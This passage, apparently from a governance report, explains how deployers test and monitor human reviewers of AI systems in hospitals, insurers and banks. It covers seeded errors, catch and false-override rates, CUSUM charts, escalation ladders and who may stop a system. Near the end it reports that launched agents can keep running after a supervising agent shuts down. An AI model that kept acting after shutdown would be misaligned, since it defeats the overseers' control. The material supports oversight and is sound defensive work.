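The design of a test partly determines how closely its scores match daily work. Soh and colleagues had ten experts in Australia each re-read up to 200 mammograms that they had reported in the clinic months or years before. Their test readings agreed reasonably well with their original reports, but less well when the researchers withheld the patients' earlier mammograms. The experts performed somewhat better overall in the test, possibly because they found more cancers. A deployer should therefore give reviewers the same information in a test that they have at work.

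Test scores may also help predict who will improve. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a study of 41 readers, those who found more cancers in the test set tended to have a larger rise in their real detection rate around the year they first took part (correlation 0.69). Readers who raised more false alarms in the test also tended to improve more, so part of the gain may have come from recalling more women.

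The people in all these tests were looking for weapons or cancers rather than AI errors, so a deployer cannot assume that its own reviewers will have the same detection rates. But it should expect similar distortions in its own tests.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a hospital plants 60 AI errors and its radiologists catch 45. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Even if they caught 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, by the formula given earlier for perfect scores.

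Detecting a change takes more seeds, because both measurements are uncertain. With the numbers below, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none.

| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 75% to 50% | About 60 |
| From 75% to 60% | About 150 |
| From 75% to 70% | About 1,250 |

Evans and colleagues planted 50 cancers in nine months. At that pace, a hospital would need more than two years to seed 150 errors, so it would notice a collapse in the catch rate but not a gradual decline. The insurer could seed 150 errors in three months by adding two or three a day to its queue of 84 claims, which is enough to track the catch rate of its four handlers as a team. To track each handler separately, it would need 600 seeded errors, or nearly ten a day, about a tenth of everything they review.

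### Diagnosing a decline

When the catch rate falls, looking at the false override rate as well gives a strong clue to what went wrong. Suppose the radiologists start with a catch rate of 75% and a false override rate of 10%, and a year later they catch only 50% of errors. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
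| Radiologists object less readily | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Radiologists discriminate less well | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

If false overrides have fallen to 2%, the radiologists are objecting less to all of the system's outputs, whether right or wrong. Their sensitivity, d′, has barely changed, but their criterion, c, has risen sharply. They may trust the system more, or be under pressure to finish quickly.

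If false overrides are still at 10%, the radiologists object to correct outputs as often as before but recognise fewer of the wrong ones, and d′ falls to 1.28. Perhaps the system has started to make subtler errors, or the radiologists are tired. The criterion, c, also rises, which can be misleading because the radiologists' cut-off has not moved from its baseline of 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the curve for correct outputs. The rise occurs because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the two bell curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together. The hospital should therefore check d′ and the false override rate before it draws any conclusion from c.

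The diagnosis needs enough correct outputs as well as enough errors. With 60 of each in each period, a fall in d′ from 1.96 to 1.28 could be due to chance, but with 150 of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

d′ also assumes that the two bell curves have equal width. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger tested this in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) by asking 31 airport screeners to judge some images normally and others with a greater readiness to object. d′ fell when the screeners objected more readily, although their ability should have stayed the same. This is probably because some weapons are much harder to see than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. AI errors also vary in how hard they are to spot, so the same could happen in oversight.

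Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

In oversight, s is the width of the curve for correct outputs divided by the width of the curve for wrong ones. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5 for X-ray images. If s were the same at the hospital, d_a would be 1.66 at baseline, 1.30 when the radiologists object less readily and 0.81 when they are worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. At that value of s, if the radiologists only became more reluctant to object and their false override rate fell to 2%, they would still catch about 61% of errors. If they caught only 50%, they would also have lost some of their ability to recognise errors, and the hospital would have missed this by looking at d′ alone. The hospital can estimate its own value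 of s by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision.

### Hazards of testing, and safeguards

**Unrealistic seeds** make reviewers look better than they are. Screeners at the airport found fault with 65% of the images in which the software projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those in which it projected one into a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest using bags more often, while keeping some trays so that screeners keep checking them. An insurer can avoid much of this problem by reusing its system's real errors and asking experienced handlers who will not take the test to reject any that look wrong.

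**Reviewers may learn to spot the tests.** They might then look for signs of planting rather than for errors. Ghanem advises keeping the set of planted cases secret and changing it regularly. If reviewers object to planted correct outputs much more often than to ordinary correct decisions of the same difficulty, they can probably tell which cases are planted. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.

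**Seeding errors makes them more common**, which can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, without raising more false alarms. In one version, students looked for both a T and an O, but all the extra trials contained the same letter, and the students improved only at finding that letter.

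Seeding may therefore keep reviewers alert only to the types of error it includes. A deployer should vary those types and use blind re-review to check how often reviewers catch real errors. It should also seed only a few errors. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which they thought too small a change to affect the radiologists. If a deployer seeds errors only during an audit, the catch rate it measures may not apply to the months without seeding.

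**A seeded case could reach a real patient or trigger a real payment.** Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers, blocked them from official reports, and told radiologists that a case was planted as soon as they tried to file an abnormal finding. A bank should block payments on seeded cases in the payment system as well as in the review queue, in case someone moves the file. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the seeded cases in circulation and account for each one at the end of each day. A reviewer could also dismiss a real error as a test, so reviewers should treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

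**Managers may use the scores to punish people.** Handlers who fear losing pay over missed seeds could object to almost everything, which is another reason to count false overrides. Small samples also make individual scores unfair. Suppose four handlers each catch 75% of errors in the long run and see 20 seeds a quarter. There is about a 35% chance that at least one will score 60% or less in a given quarter, and about an 82% chance that this will happen at least once in a year.

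At European airports, a screener who scores below the minimum gets extra training and must pass a separate test before returning to work. A deployer can likewise treat a low score as a reason to test a reviewer further, and keep results on seeded cases out of decisions on pay and discipline.

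## Monitoring the system and its oversight separately

A test shows how well reviewers catch errors during the weeks it covers. Afterwards the vendor may update the system, different kinds of cases may arrive, or the reviewers may become less careful. A deployer therefore has to keep measuring both the system and its oversight. It needs separate indicators for each, because faults in the system and lapses in review need different fixes.

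| System indicator | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Error rate against later outcomes | The system has become more or less accurate |
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or types of scanner | New cases differ from those in earlier tests |
| Calibration of confidence scores | The review threshold no longer selects the right cases |
| Outages and number of cases processed | Cases are bypassing the system |
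| Version changes | Earlier measurements may no longer apply |

| Oversight indicator | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Override rate | The system, the reviewers or both have changed |
| Review time | Reviewers are skimming, or the cases are easier or harder |
| Queue length | Reviewers may soon have to rush |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Standards have drifted apart, or cases are harder |
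| Catch rate and false override rate | Reviewers have become better or worse at judging outputs |

Simple system indicators, such as how often an algorithm runs, can reveal serious faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. Checking the accuracy of outputs would not have revealed this fault, because the algorithm was no longer producing any.

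Mayo staff also chart how often reviewers respond to some of the algorithms' results. One sudden peak came from a new user who wanted one algorithm's results but was also responding to another's by mistake, and the team improved its training materials.

A system failure can also change the oversight indicators. When an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, Mayo's imaging specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. A manager who saw only the longer times might have blamed the specialists.

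The two sets of indicators should have different owners, though someone must still look at both sets together. At the insurer from the earlier sections, the team that runs the AI system could own the system indicators, and a quality team that manages neither the system nor the claims handlers could own the oversight indicators. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends clear accountability, partly because of conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance while a senior radiologist audits decisions.

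The two sets also need separate data. If the insurer estimates the system's error rate by counting its handlers' overrides, careless handlers will make the system look more accurate. The insurer should instead estimate it from blind re-review or later outcomes.

### Why an override rate means little alone

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time and its reviewers override 0.3% of its outputs. Even if every override corrected an error, the reviewers would have caught only 15% of the errors (0.3 divided by 2). In the notation used earlier, where e is the error rate, k the catch rate and f the false override rate,

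override rate = ek + (1 − e)f

The last term cannot be negative, so

k ≤ override rate / e

The catch rate is below this ceiling if any overrides were wrong. If reviewers wrongly overrode 0.1% of correct outputs, they caught about 10% of the errors.

A deployer can calculate the ceiling from its logs and an audit of the system's errors, without seeding cases. The result is only as precise as the audit. For example, if experts found 40 errors in 2,000 outputs, the true error rate could be from about 1.5% to 2.7%, which puts the ceiling between 11% and 20%.

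Both rates must also cover the same cases. In the insurer's review queue, 6.5% of the system's decisions are wrong and handlers override 4.8%, so they can catch at most 74% of the errors, and they actually catch 60%. Dividing 4.8% by the 2% error rate across all claims would give a meaningless ceiling of more than 200%.

A high override rate is harder to interpret. The insurer's rate is 4.8% because the system is fairly inaccurate on this set of claims and handlers rarely override its correct decisions. But the rate would also be 4.8% if the system were wrong on only 2% of claims and handlers caught the same share of its errors but overrode 3.7% of its correct decisions.

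A disagreement between a clinician and an AI is weak evidence of which one is wrong. In the Singapore mammography study by Goh and colleagues, the AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings (55%) where consultants disagreed with it, and in 67% of those where junior residents did. These shares would differ in routine screening, where cancer is far rarer.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers reject outputs and how long they spend, and reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. The reasons can help distinguish between the two explanations for a high correction rate. For example, if most overrides cite a missing document, an auditor can check whether it was really missing.

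### Reading the two sets together

The next table combines trends in the system's error rate and the override rate. It applies only if the rule for selecting cases has not changed.

| System errors | Overrides | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | Reviewers object less readily, or make fewer wrong overrides | Catch rate and false override rate on seeded cases; review time |
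| Steady | Rising | Reviewers have become suspicious, or catch more errors | False override rate; reasons for recent overrides |
| Rising | Steady | Reviewers are missing the additional errors | Blind re-review of accepted cases |
| Rising | Rising | The system is worse and reviewers have noticed | Version and input changes; queue length |
| Falling | Steady | Reviewers are overriding more correct outputs | False override rate since the system improved |
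| Falling | Falling | The system has improved, or the error count depends on what reviewers report | Source of the error rate |

Suppose errors in the insurer's queue stay at 6.5% while overrides fall from 4.8% to 3.9%. The handlers may have stopped making wrong overrides while still catching 60% of errors, which would be an improvement. Or they may be making wrong overrides as often as before and catching only 46% of errors. Seeded cases, some wrong and some correct, would show which has happened.

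If errors rise to 10% while overrides stay at 4.8%, a manager who looks only at the override rate will see nothing unusual. But if the handlers were still catching 60% of errors, they would be overriding about 6.9% of claims. At 4.8%, they are catching only 39% of errors, assuming wrong overrides are as common as before.

Monitoring disagreement between reviewers also requires a baseline. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs of clinicians assessed the same alerts and gave the same answer to the first question in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair. A hospital whose reviewers disagree on 30% of cases cannot tell whether something is wrong without knowing their usual rate of disagreement.

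Growing agreement with the AI can be equally ambiguous. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform that separately tracks inputs, AI outputs and readers' agreement with the AI. The test simulated the use of two chest X-ray systems at two trusts (hospital groups) in Britain's National Health Service. Over ten sessions in three months, readers at one trust accepted the AI's findings at a stable rate, while those at the other accepted them more and more often.

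The researchers, some of whom work for the platform's maker, suggest that automation bias was developing. But they did not measure the AI's accuracy, so the readers may instead have learned when its findings were reliable. Seeding a few errors in each session would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Charting the catch rate

Weekly catch rates vary by chance, so a deployer needs a rule for deciding when a decline is probably real. A *Shewhart chart*, the basic type of control chart, raises an alarm when a single result falls outside set limits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) puts the usual limits at three standard deviations on either side of the baseline. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls, so several poor weeks can raise an alarm even if none is extreme.

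Suppose the insurer seeds ten errors a week. Handlers who catch 60% will miss four on average, and handlers who catch 40% will miss six. To detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the insurer subtracts the midpoint, five, from each week's misses and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + misses − 5)

It investigates when the total reaches 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
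|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Misses minus 5 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **4** |

The handlers caught 60% of seeded errors in the first four weeks and 40% in the next four. The chart raised an alarm in week 8. A Shewhart chart that needed eight misses in one week to raise an alarm would not have raised one.

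Any such rule will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, which is the average time to an alarm. It should be long when performance is stable and short after a real change. For the insurer's chart, the choice of alarm level has these effects:

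| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a fall to 40% | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 82 hours a year |
| 4 | 89 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 34 hours a year |
| 5 | 210 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 14 hours a year |

The last column assumes that the insurer works 50 weeks a year and responds to each alarm by re-reviewing 300 claims at 12 minutes each. Raising the alarm level from 3 to 4 saves about 48 hours a year but delays detection by a week. The queue contains about 26 system errors a week, so if the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, each week of delay lets through about five more errors.

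The Shewhart rule of eight misses gives a false alarm about every 81 weeks, close to the rate for the CUSUM at level 4, but it detects real declines more slowly. It takes six weeks on average to detect a fall to 40%, compared with 4.2 for the CUSUM, and 18 weeks to detect a fall to 50%, compared with 12. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar difference in escalator maintenance records. Its CUSUM could detect a change by the 16th observation even with a strict alarm level, while a Shewhart chart missed the change even with a lenient one.

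A higher alarm level can also make a chart miss some changes. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether clinical risk models are fair to different groups of patients, tested CUSUM charts on 48 runs with an artificial shift. Raising the alarm level from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. But it reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and roughly doubled the average delay for detected shifts.

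False alarms add up when a deployer runs many charts. Ten independent charts like the insurer's, each with an alarm level of 4, would together raise a false alarm about every nine weeks. Managers who get used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one, so a large hospital may need higher alarm levels for its less critical systems.

A change in the cases can also set off an alarm. Luis and colleagues adjusted their charts of AI outputs for patients' age and sex so that an influx of older patients would not look like a fault in the AI. The insurer can keep the mix of types and difficulty of its seeded errors constant from week to week.

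*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts for another form of oversight, in which one AI system judges another's work and clinicians audit a random sample of the judgements. The chart would track how often the clinicians disagree with the AI judge. Disagreement could increase because of a change in the judge, the system it judges or the mix of patients, so an alarm should lead to an investigation of all three before anyone decides what to fix.

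### When outcomes arrive late or never

Some of these indicators depend on knowing the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research that found the right answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. The problem takes a different form in each sector.

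In credit, a high-side override is a person's rejection of a risk that the system considered acceptable, according to Open Risk Manual, an online reference work. A bank cannot easily judge these overrides because a refused loan has no repayment record. It can partly remedy this by letting the system's approval stand in a small random share of these cases.

Suppose the bank makes 200 small loans this way and 10 borrowers default. The default rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If the bank loses money only when more than 10% default, its officers have probably been turning away good customers. The bank has to accept some losses to learn this, and should exclude anyone the loan could push into serious debt. The result applies only to similar small loans.

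An insurer can learn from appeals against refused claims, but a low number of appeals does not necessarily mean that errors are rare. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. The insurer should also re-review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

In hospitals, a missed diagnosis may take months or years to come to light, which makes recent performance look better than it is. Suppose that by the end of September a regional screening service knows of 50 cancers that it missed in January and 38 that it missed in June. The January misses have had five more months to come to light, so the service should compare all months after the same length of time. If it knew of only 20 of the January misses after three months, June was worse than January.

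The hospital can get earlier evidence by having experts re-read a random sample of scans, including those that both the AI and the radiologist passed as clear. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) recommend a method called EMM that signals in real time when confidence in an AI output is low. These signals can direct attention to doubtful cases before anyone confirms the diagnosis, but they can't replace the random sample, because confidence is high in some outputs that are wrong.

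Hospitals also need to keep their records until the outcomes are known. The FAMOS platform kept raw data for only 30 days. At one of the two trusts, the researchers extracted the study data after that period, so they could not report on the AI's inputs or outputs there.

Grid emergencies are too rare to give a useful error rate. If a control room has no blackouts in three years, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. The control room should therefore also count more frequent warning signs, such as AI recommendations that would overload a line or that use outdated readings. It can chart these events in the same way as the seeded errors above, although a fall in minor events does not guarantee a fall in major ones.

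A control room can also estimate what would have happened without an operator's override by running the recorded conditions through a simulation of the grid. This gives some evidence about whether the override was right, provided the simulation behaves like the real grid.

### How many organisations monitor their AI and its reviewers

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey that included 1,587 US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024. Of these hospitals, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. The answers are self-reported, and a hospital could count a single evaluation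 as monitoring.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards. It recommends that they at least set how often to monitor, which measures to report and what results should lead them to reconsider a tool.

The amount of AI to monitor has since grown. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals that reported any of the 16 listed uses of AI reported about nine on average. If each use needs separate indicators for the system and its oversight, a hospital could soon have dozens of charts to monitor.

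These surveys do not show how many hospitals measure their reviewers' performance. In its latest survey, the American Hospital Association (2026) asked hospitals what share of their AI models they have evaluated for accuracy and bias, whether they monitor the models after introducing them, and who is accountable for evaluating them. It did not ask whether hospitals measure how many AI errors their staff catch. Rao and colleagues also suggest that researchers have given relatively little attention to monitoring how people interact with AI.

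Even a hospital with an advanced monitoring programme may have little data on its reviewers. At the Mayo Clinic, people review the output of all 17 algorithms. For four of them, radiologists can record whether they accept an output, reject it or send it for correction. For another four, imaging specialists correct the output before a clinician inspects it. Cook and colleagues report that nobody formally records the reviewers' responses for the remaining nine, so the clinic could not calculate a reliable override rate for those nine from its logs.

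Comparable survey figures for banks and insurers are scarce. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company MongoDB, argues that the industry still needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. The article cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent. A bank with similar costs has a financial reason to find out how many errors that oversight catches.

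## Escalating system failures and oversight failures

A deployer should decide in advance who responds to each kind of alarm from a monitoring chart, how quickly, and what they may change without asking permission. The response should start small and become more drastic if the problem persists. System failures and oversight failures need different remedies, so each needs its own escalation plan.

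| Step | If the system is failing | If the oversight is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the case | Re-review recent cases that reviewers accepted |
| 2 | Restrict the system to uses where it still works | Cut the number of cases per reviewer |
| 3 | Return to an earlier version | Add an independent reader |
| 4 | Switch to a fallback, such as manual work | Narrow what the AI may do |
| 5 | Suspend the system until it passes new tests | Stop counting review as a safeguard |

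A deployer can skip steps on an escalation ladder, and should suspend the system immediately if people are in danger and the fallback is safe. It should also watch how the ladders for system failures and oversight failures affect each other. The simplest way to restrict a failing system is to send its cases to human reviewers, but this gives them more to check and can cause an oversight failure.

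At the last step in escalating an oversight failure, the deployer calculates risk as if reviewers caught nothing and asks whether the system is safe enough alone, though reviewers may go on reading cases. Engineers face a similar question when they count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. *Demystifying alarm management standards*, an industry white paper, warns that some plants assume operators are unrealistically reliable, especially where alarms arrive too fast to manage. According to *Alarm system management procedures*, a post on an engineering forum, a plant that claims its alarm and operator together fail less than one time in ten must treat them as a formal safety system. The insurer's handlers miss 40% of errors, a failure rate far above that threshold.

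### Trigger tables for one deployment

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a minimum review budget, named responsibility for the whole system, and rollback criteria tied to concrete failure thresholds. The next two tables show how the insurer from the earlier sections might follow these recommendations. The thresholds are illustrative, and the insurer should name a person and a deputy for each job title.

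| System failure | Trigger | Deadline | Owner | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the case | Someone confirms a wrong decision | Same day | Claims handler | Change the decision |
| Restrict use | One type of claim is wrong at twice its usual rate | 1 working day | Head of claims | Take that type away from the system |
| Earlier version | Errors rise after an update | 1 working day | Head of AI operations | Roll back without the vendor's consent |
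| Fallback | The earlier version is unavailable or no better | 4 hours | Operations director | Move staff and delay claims |
| Suspend | Serious errors continue despite the earlier steps | 15 minutes | Duty manager | Stop all automated decisions and payments |

| Oversight failure | Trigger | Deadline | Owner | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-review | The chart of seeded errors reaches 4 | Start in 1 working day | Head of quality | Reopen claims and borrow staff from other teams |
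| Cut volume | More than 30 claims per handler, two days running | Same day | Operations director | Miss turnaround targets |
| Independent reader | Handlers catch 25 or fewer of 50 fresh seeded errors | 1 week | Head of quality | Pay for readers from outside the team |
| Narrow the AI's role | Catch rate still below 50% after eight more weeks | 2 working days | Chief risk officer | Stop the AI refusing claims or making large payments |
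| Stop counting review | Handlers catch fewer than 15 of 50 seeded errors | 1 working day | Chief risk officer | Withdraw approval for uses that depend on review |

The last threshold comes from the break-even formula given earlier. In the insurer's review queue, where 6.5% of decisions are wrong, review is worthwhile only if handlers catch more than about 18% of errors. If they catch 14 of 50, their true catch rate could be as low as 17%.

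### How many past cases to reopen

In the last section's example, the insurer's chart raised an alarm in week 8. Handlers had probably been missing more errors for some time, so the insurer has to decide how far back to look.

Medical laboratories have the same problem when a test on a control sample fails. According to *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, the 2012 edition of the standard ISO 15189 requires them to evaluate patients' results obtained since the last successful control. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* describes a procedure in which the laboratory stops issuing results, fixes the fault, and then retests samples in batches of ten, starting with the most recent, until a whole batch needs no correction.

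Batches of ten would be too small for the insurer. Even when its handlers catch only 40% of errors, about 96% of the decisions they accept are correct, so a batch of ten has a 66% chance of containing no errors. Larger batches would only partly solve the problem, because about 2.7% of accepted decisions are wrong even in a normal week.

The chart gives a better starting point. Its running total was last at zero at the end of week 4, so the decline most likely began in week 5. Handlers accepted about 1,540 decisions in weeks 5 to 8, including about 62 errors, which is 21 more than usual. Reopening them all at 12 minutes each would take about 310 hours, so the insurer should first confirm that the decline is real:

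1. Experienced staff from another team check that the recent seeded errors were fair. Laboratories similarly test a fresh vial of control material in case the old one has spoiled.
2. The insurer gives its handlers 50 new seeded errors over two weeks.
3. Meanwhile, the outside staff re-review the 300 accepted decisions where an error would do most harm, such as refusals and large payments. This takes 60 hours.
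4. If the handlers catch 25 or fewer of the 50, the outside staff reopen the other 1,240.

Under this rule, the insurer has about a 10% chance of reopening the remaining claims if the catch rate is still 60%, and about a 6% chance of leaving them closed if the catch rate has fallen to 40%.

Some cases can't be re-examined. A laboratory with no sample left issues a corrected report stating that the result is invalid. An insurer that no longer has the documents could tell the customer that its decision may be wrong and ask for new evidence.

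### Why an oversight failure must go outside the review team

Reviewers cannot report errors they did not notice, and a team leader with turnaround targets has a reason not to look for them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before any harmful error gets through.

The handlers are also poor at finding their own misses. If outside staff catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent of the handlers', they would find about 37 of the 62 errors in the reopened claims. The handlers now miss 60% of errors, and if their second reading depends heavily on their first, they would miss 80% of the errors they missed before. They would find only about 12 of the 62, and at the costs used earlier, having them review the reopened claims would lose more than it gained.

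The person who receives the report must also be able to act on it. In Gaube and colleagues' job-interview example, the real-time overseer can ignore the AI's assessment of one applicant, but the systemic and compliance overseers can stop the AI and warn the other layers. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly separates a model's owners from an independent risk function and an internal audit function.

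If a manager responds to missed errors by having people check more cases, they may catch fewer errors in total. Suppose the insurer also sends its four handlers the 30,000 claims in the next confidence band. Together they would have about 200 claims a day instead of 84, with seven minutes for each. If the rush lowers their catch rate from 40% to 30%, they will catch 480 errors a year instead of 520, despite reading two and a half times as many claims. They will also override about 300 more correct decisions.

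Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum caseload per reviewer. When cases exceed that limit, the deployer must slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers.

### Alert overload

Alerts can overload people too, including those who run the escalation ladders. Industrial control rooms have long had benchmarks for alarm load, mainly from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of engineering equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the benchmarks from both.

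| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, act and see the process recover. Many plants have struggled to meet this target. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of 37 consoles met it in normal operation.

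Alerts from an AI system count towards the same total. A grid operator who already gets six alarms an hour is at the target, and an AI tool that adds seven more would push the rate into the poor range. The benchmarks suit large process plants, so hospitals and banks should work out their own limits from the time a proper response takes. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

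In hospitals, clinicians often dismiss alerts that are too frequent or not useful enough. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. In the paper's own study of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting a reminder. Clinicians who received more repeated reminders about the same patient also accepted fewer.

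However, the study found no link between acceptance and how many patients or visits a clinician had. This is evidence against a simple rule that more work leads to more dismissals, although annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed each visit was. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not decline over time. The study compared different clinicians and did not check whether each dismissal was right, so it cannot prove that extra alerts made anyone less safe.

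### Grouping, ranking and removing alerts

Several alerts often have one cause. At the Sizewell nuclear power station in England, engineers reviewing four duplicate sets of reactor protection equipment found that a rule of "one cause, one alarm" would cut 696 alarms to 233, according to a synopsis from an IEE engineering colloquium. At the insurer, a faulty update might change the confidence scores, raise the error rate and lengthen the queue. Staff should receive one incident that lists all three alerts. It should still show system and oversight problems separately, because rolling back the update will not clear the queue.

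Alerts also need ranking by how much harm could follow and how soon someone must act. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Only high-priority alerts should interrupt people's work or block an action.

A Shanghai hospital checked prescriptions with a rule-based system that used three ranks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the system flagged in 2024.

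| Rank | What the physician had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The ranks covered different problems, so how forcefully each alert interrupted the physician does not fully explain the gap. But the reminders made up 42% of all flags and stopped almost nothing, so the hospital could ask whether they were worth showing.

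An increase in alerts does not always reduce the attention they get. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and flags for that drug rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped also rose, because 85% of the year's flags for the spray led to a stopped prescription. Flags about whether a drug suited the diagnosis made up a third of the total, but under 2% of them led to a stopped prescription.

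Deployers should start with the few alerts that cause most of the unnecessary work, which control-room engineers call "bad actors". *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that alerted physicians if they began checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished. Before removing an alert, deployers should check whether people were right to dismiss it, since catching a rare but serious problem can justify many false alarms.

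### Who can stop the system

A reviewer's objection protects people only if it takes effect. At the Shanghai hospital, physicians could overrule a pharmacist's objection by writing down a reason. Pharmacists objected to 220 prescriptions, but physicians rejected the objection in 60 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions went through.

The system also allowed a prescription to go ahead if a pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. This time limit ran out in 295 of the 1,384 cases sent to pharmacists, and 221 of those prescriptions went through. With this default, prescriptions can go through unreviewed when pharmacists are overloaded. Deployers should instead hold high-risk cases until someone responds, unless the delay would be more dangerous than the error.

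In November 2026, the US bank regulator OCC told its examiners that reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to pause or halt an AI system's action, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). Making an AI system easier to stop than to restart is usually sensible. At the insurer, any handler could pause a type of claim, but only the chief risk officer could restart it, and only after new tests.

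Shutting down an AI system also has to deal with everything the system has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. Reid and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which a supervising agent shuts down but the agents it launched keep running. Staff therefore need to stop new actions, cancel pending ones and list completed ones for correction.

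### When suspension is safe

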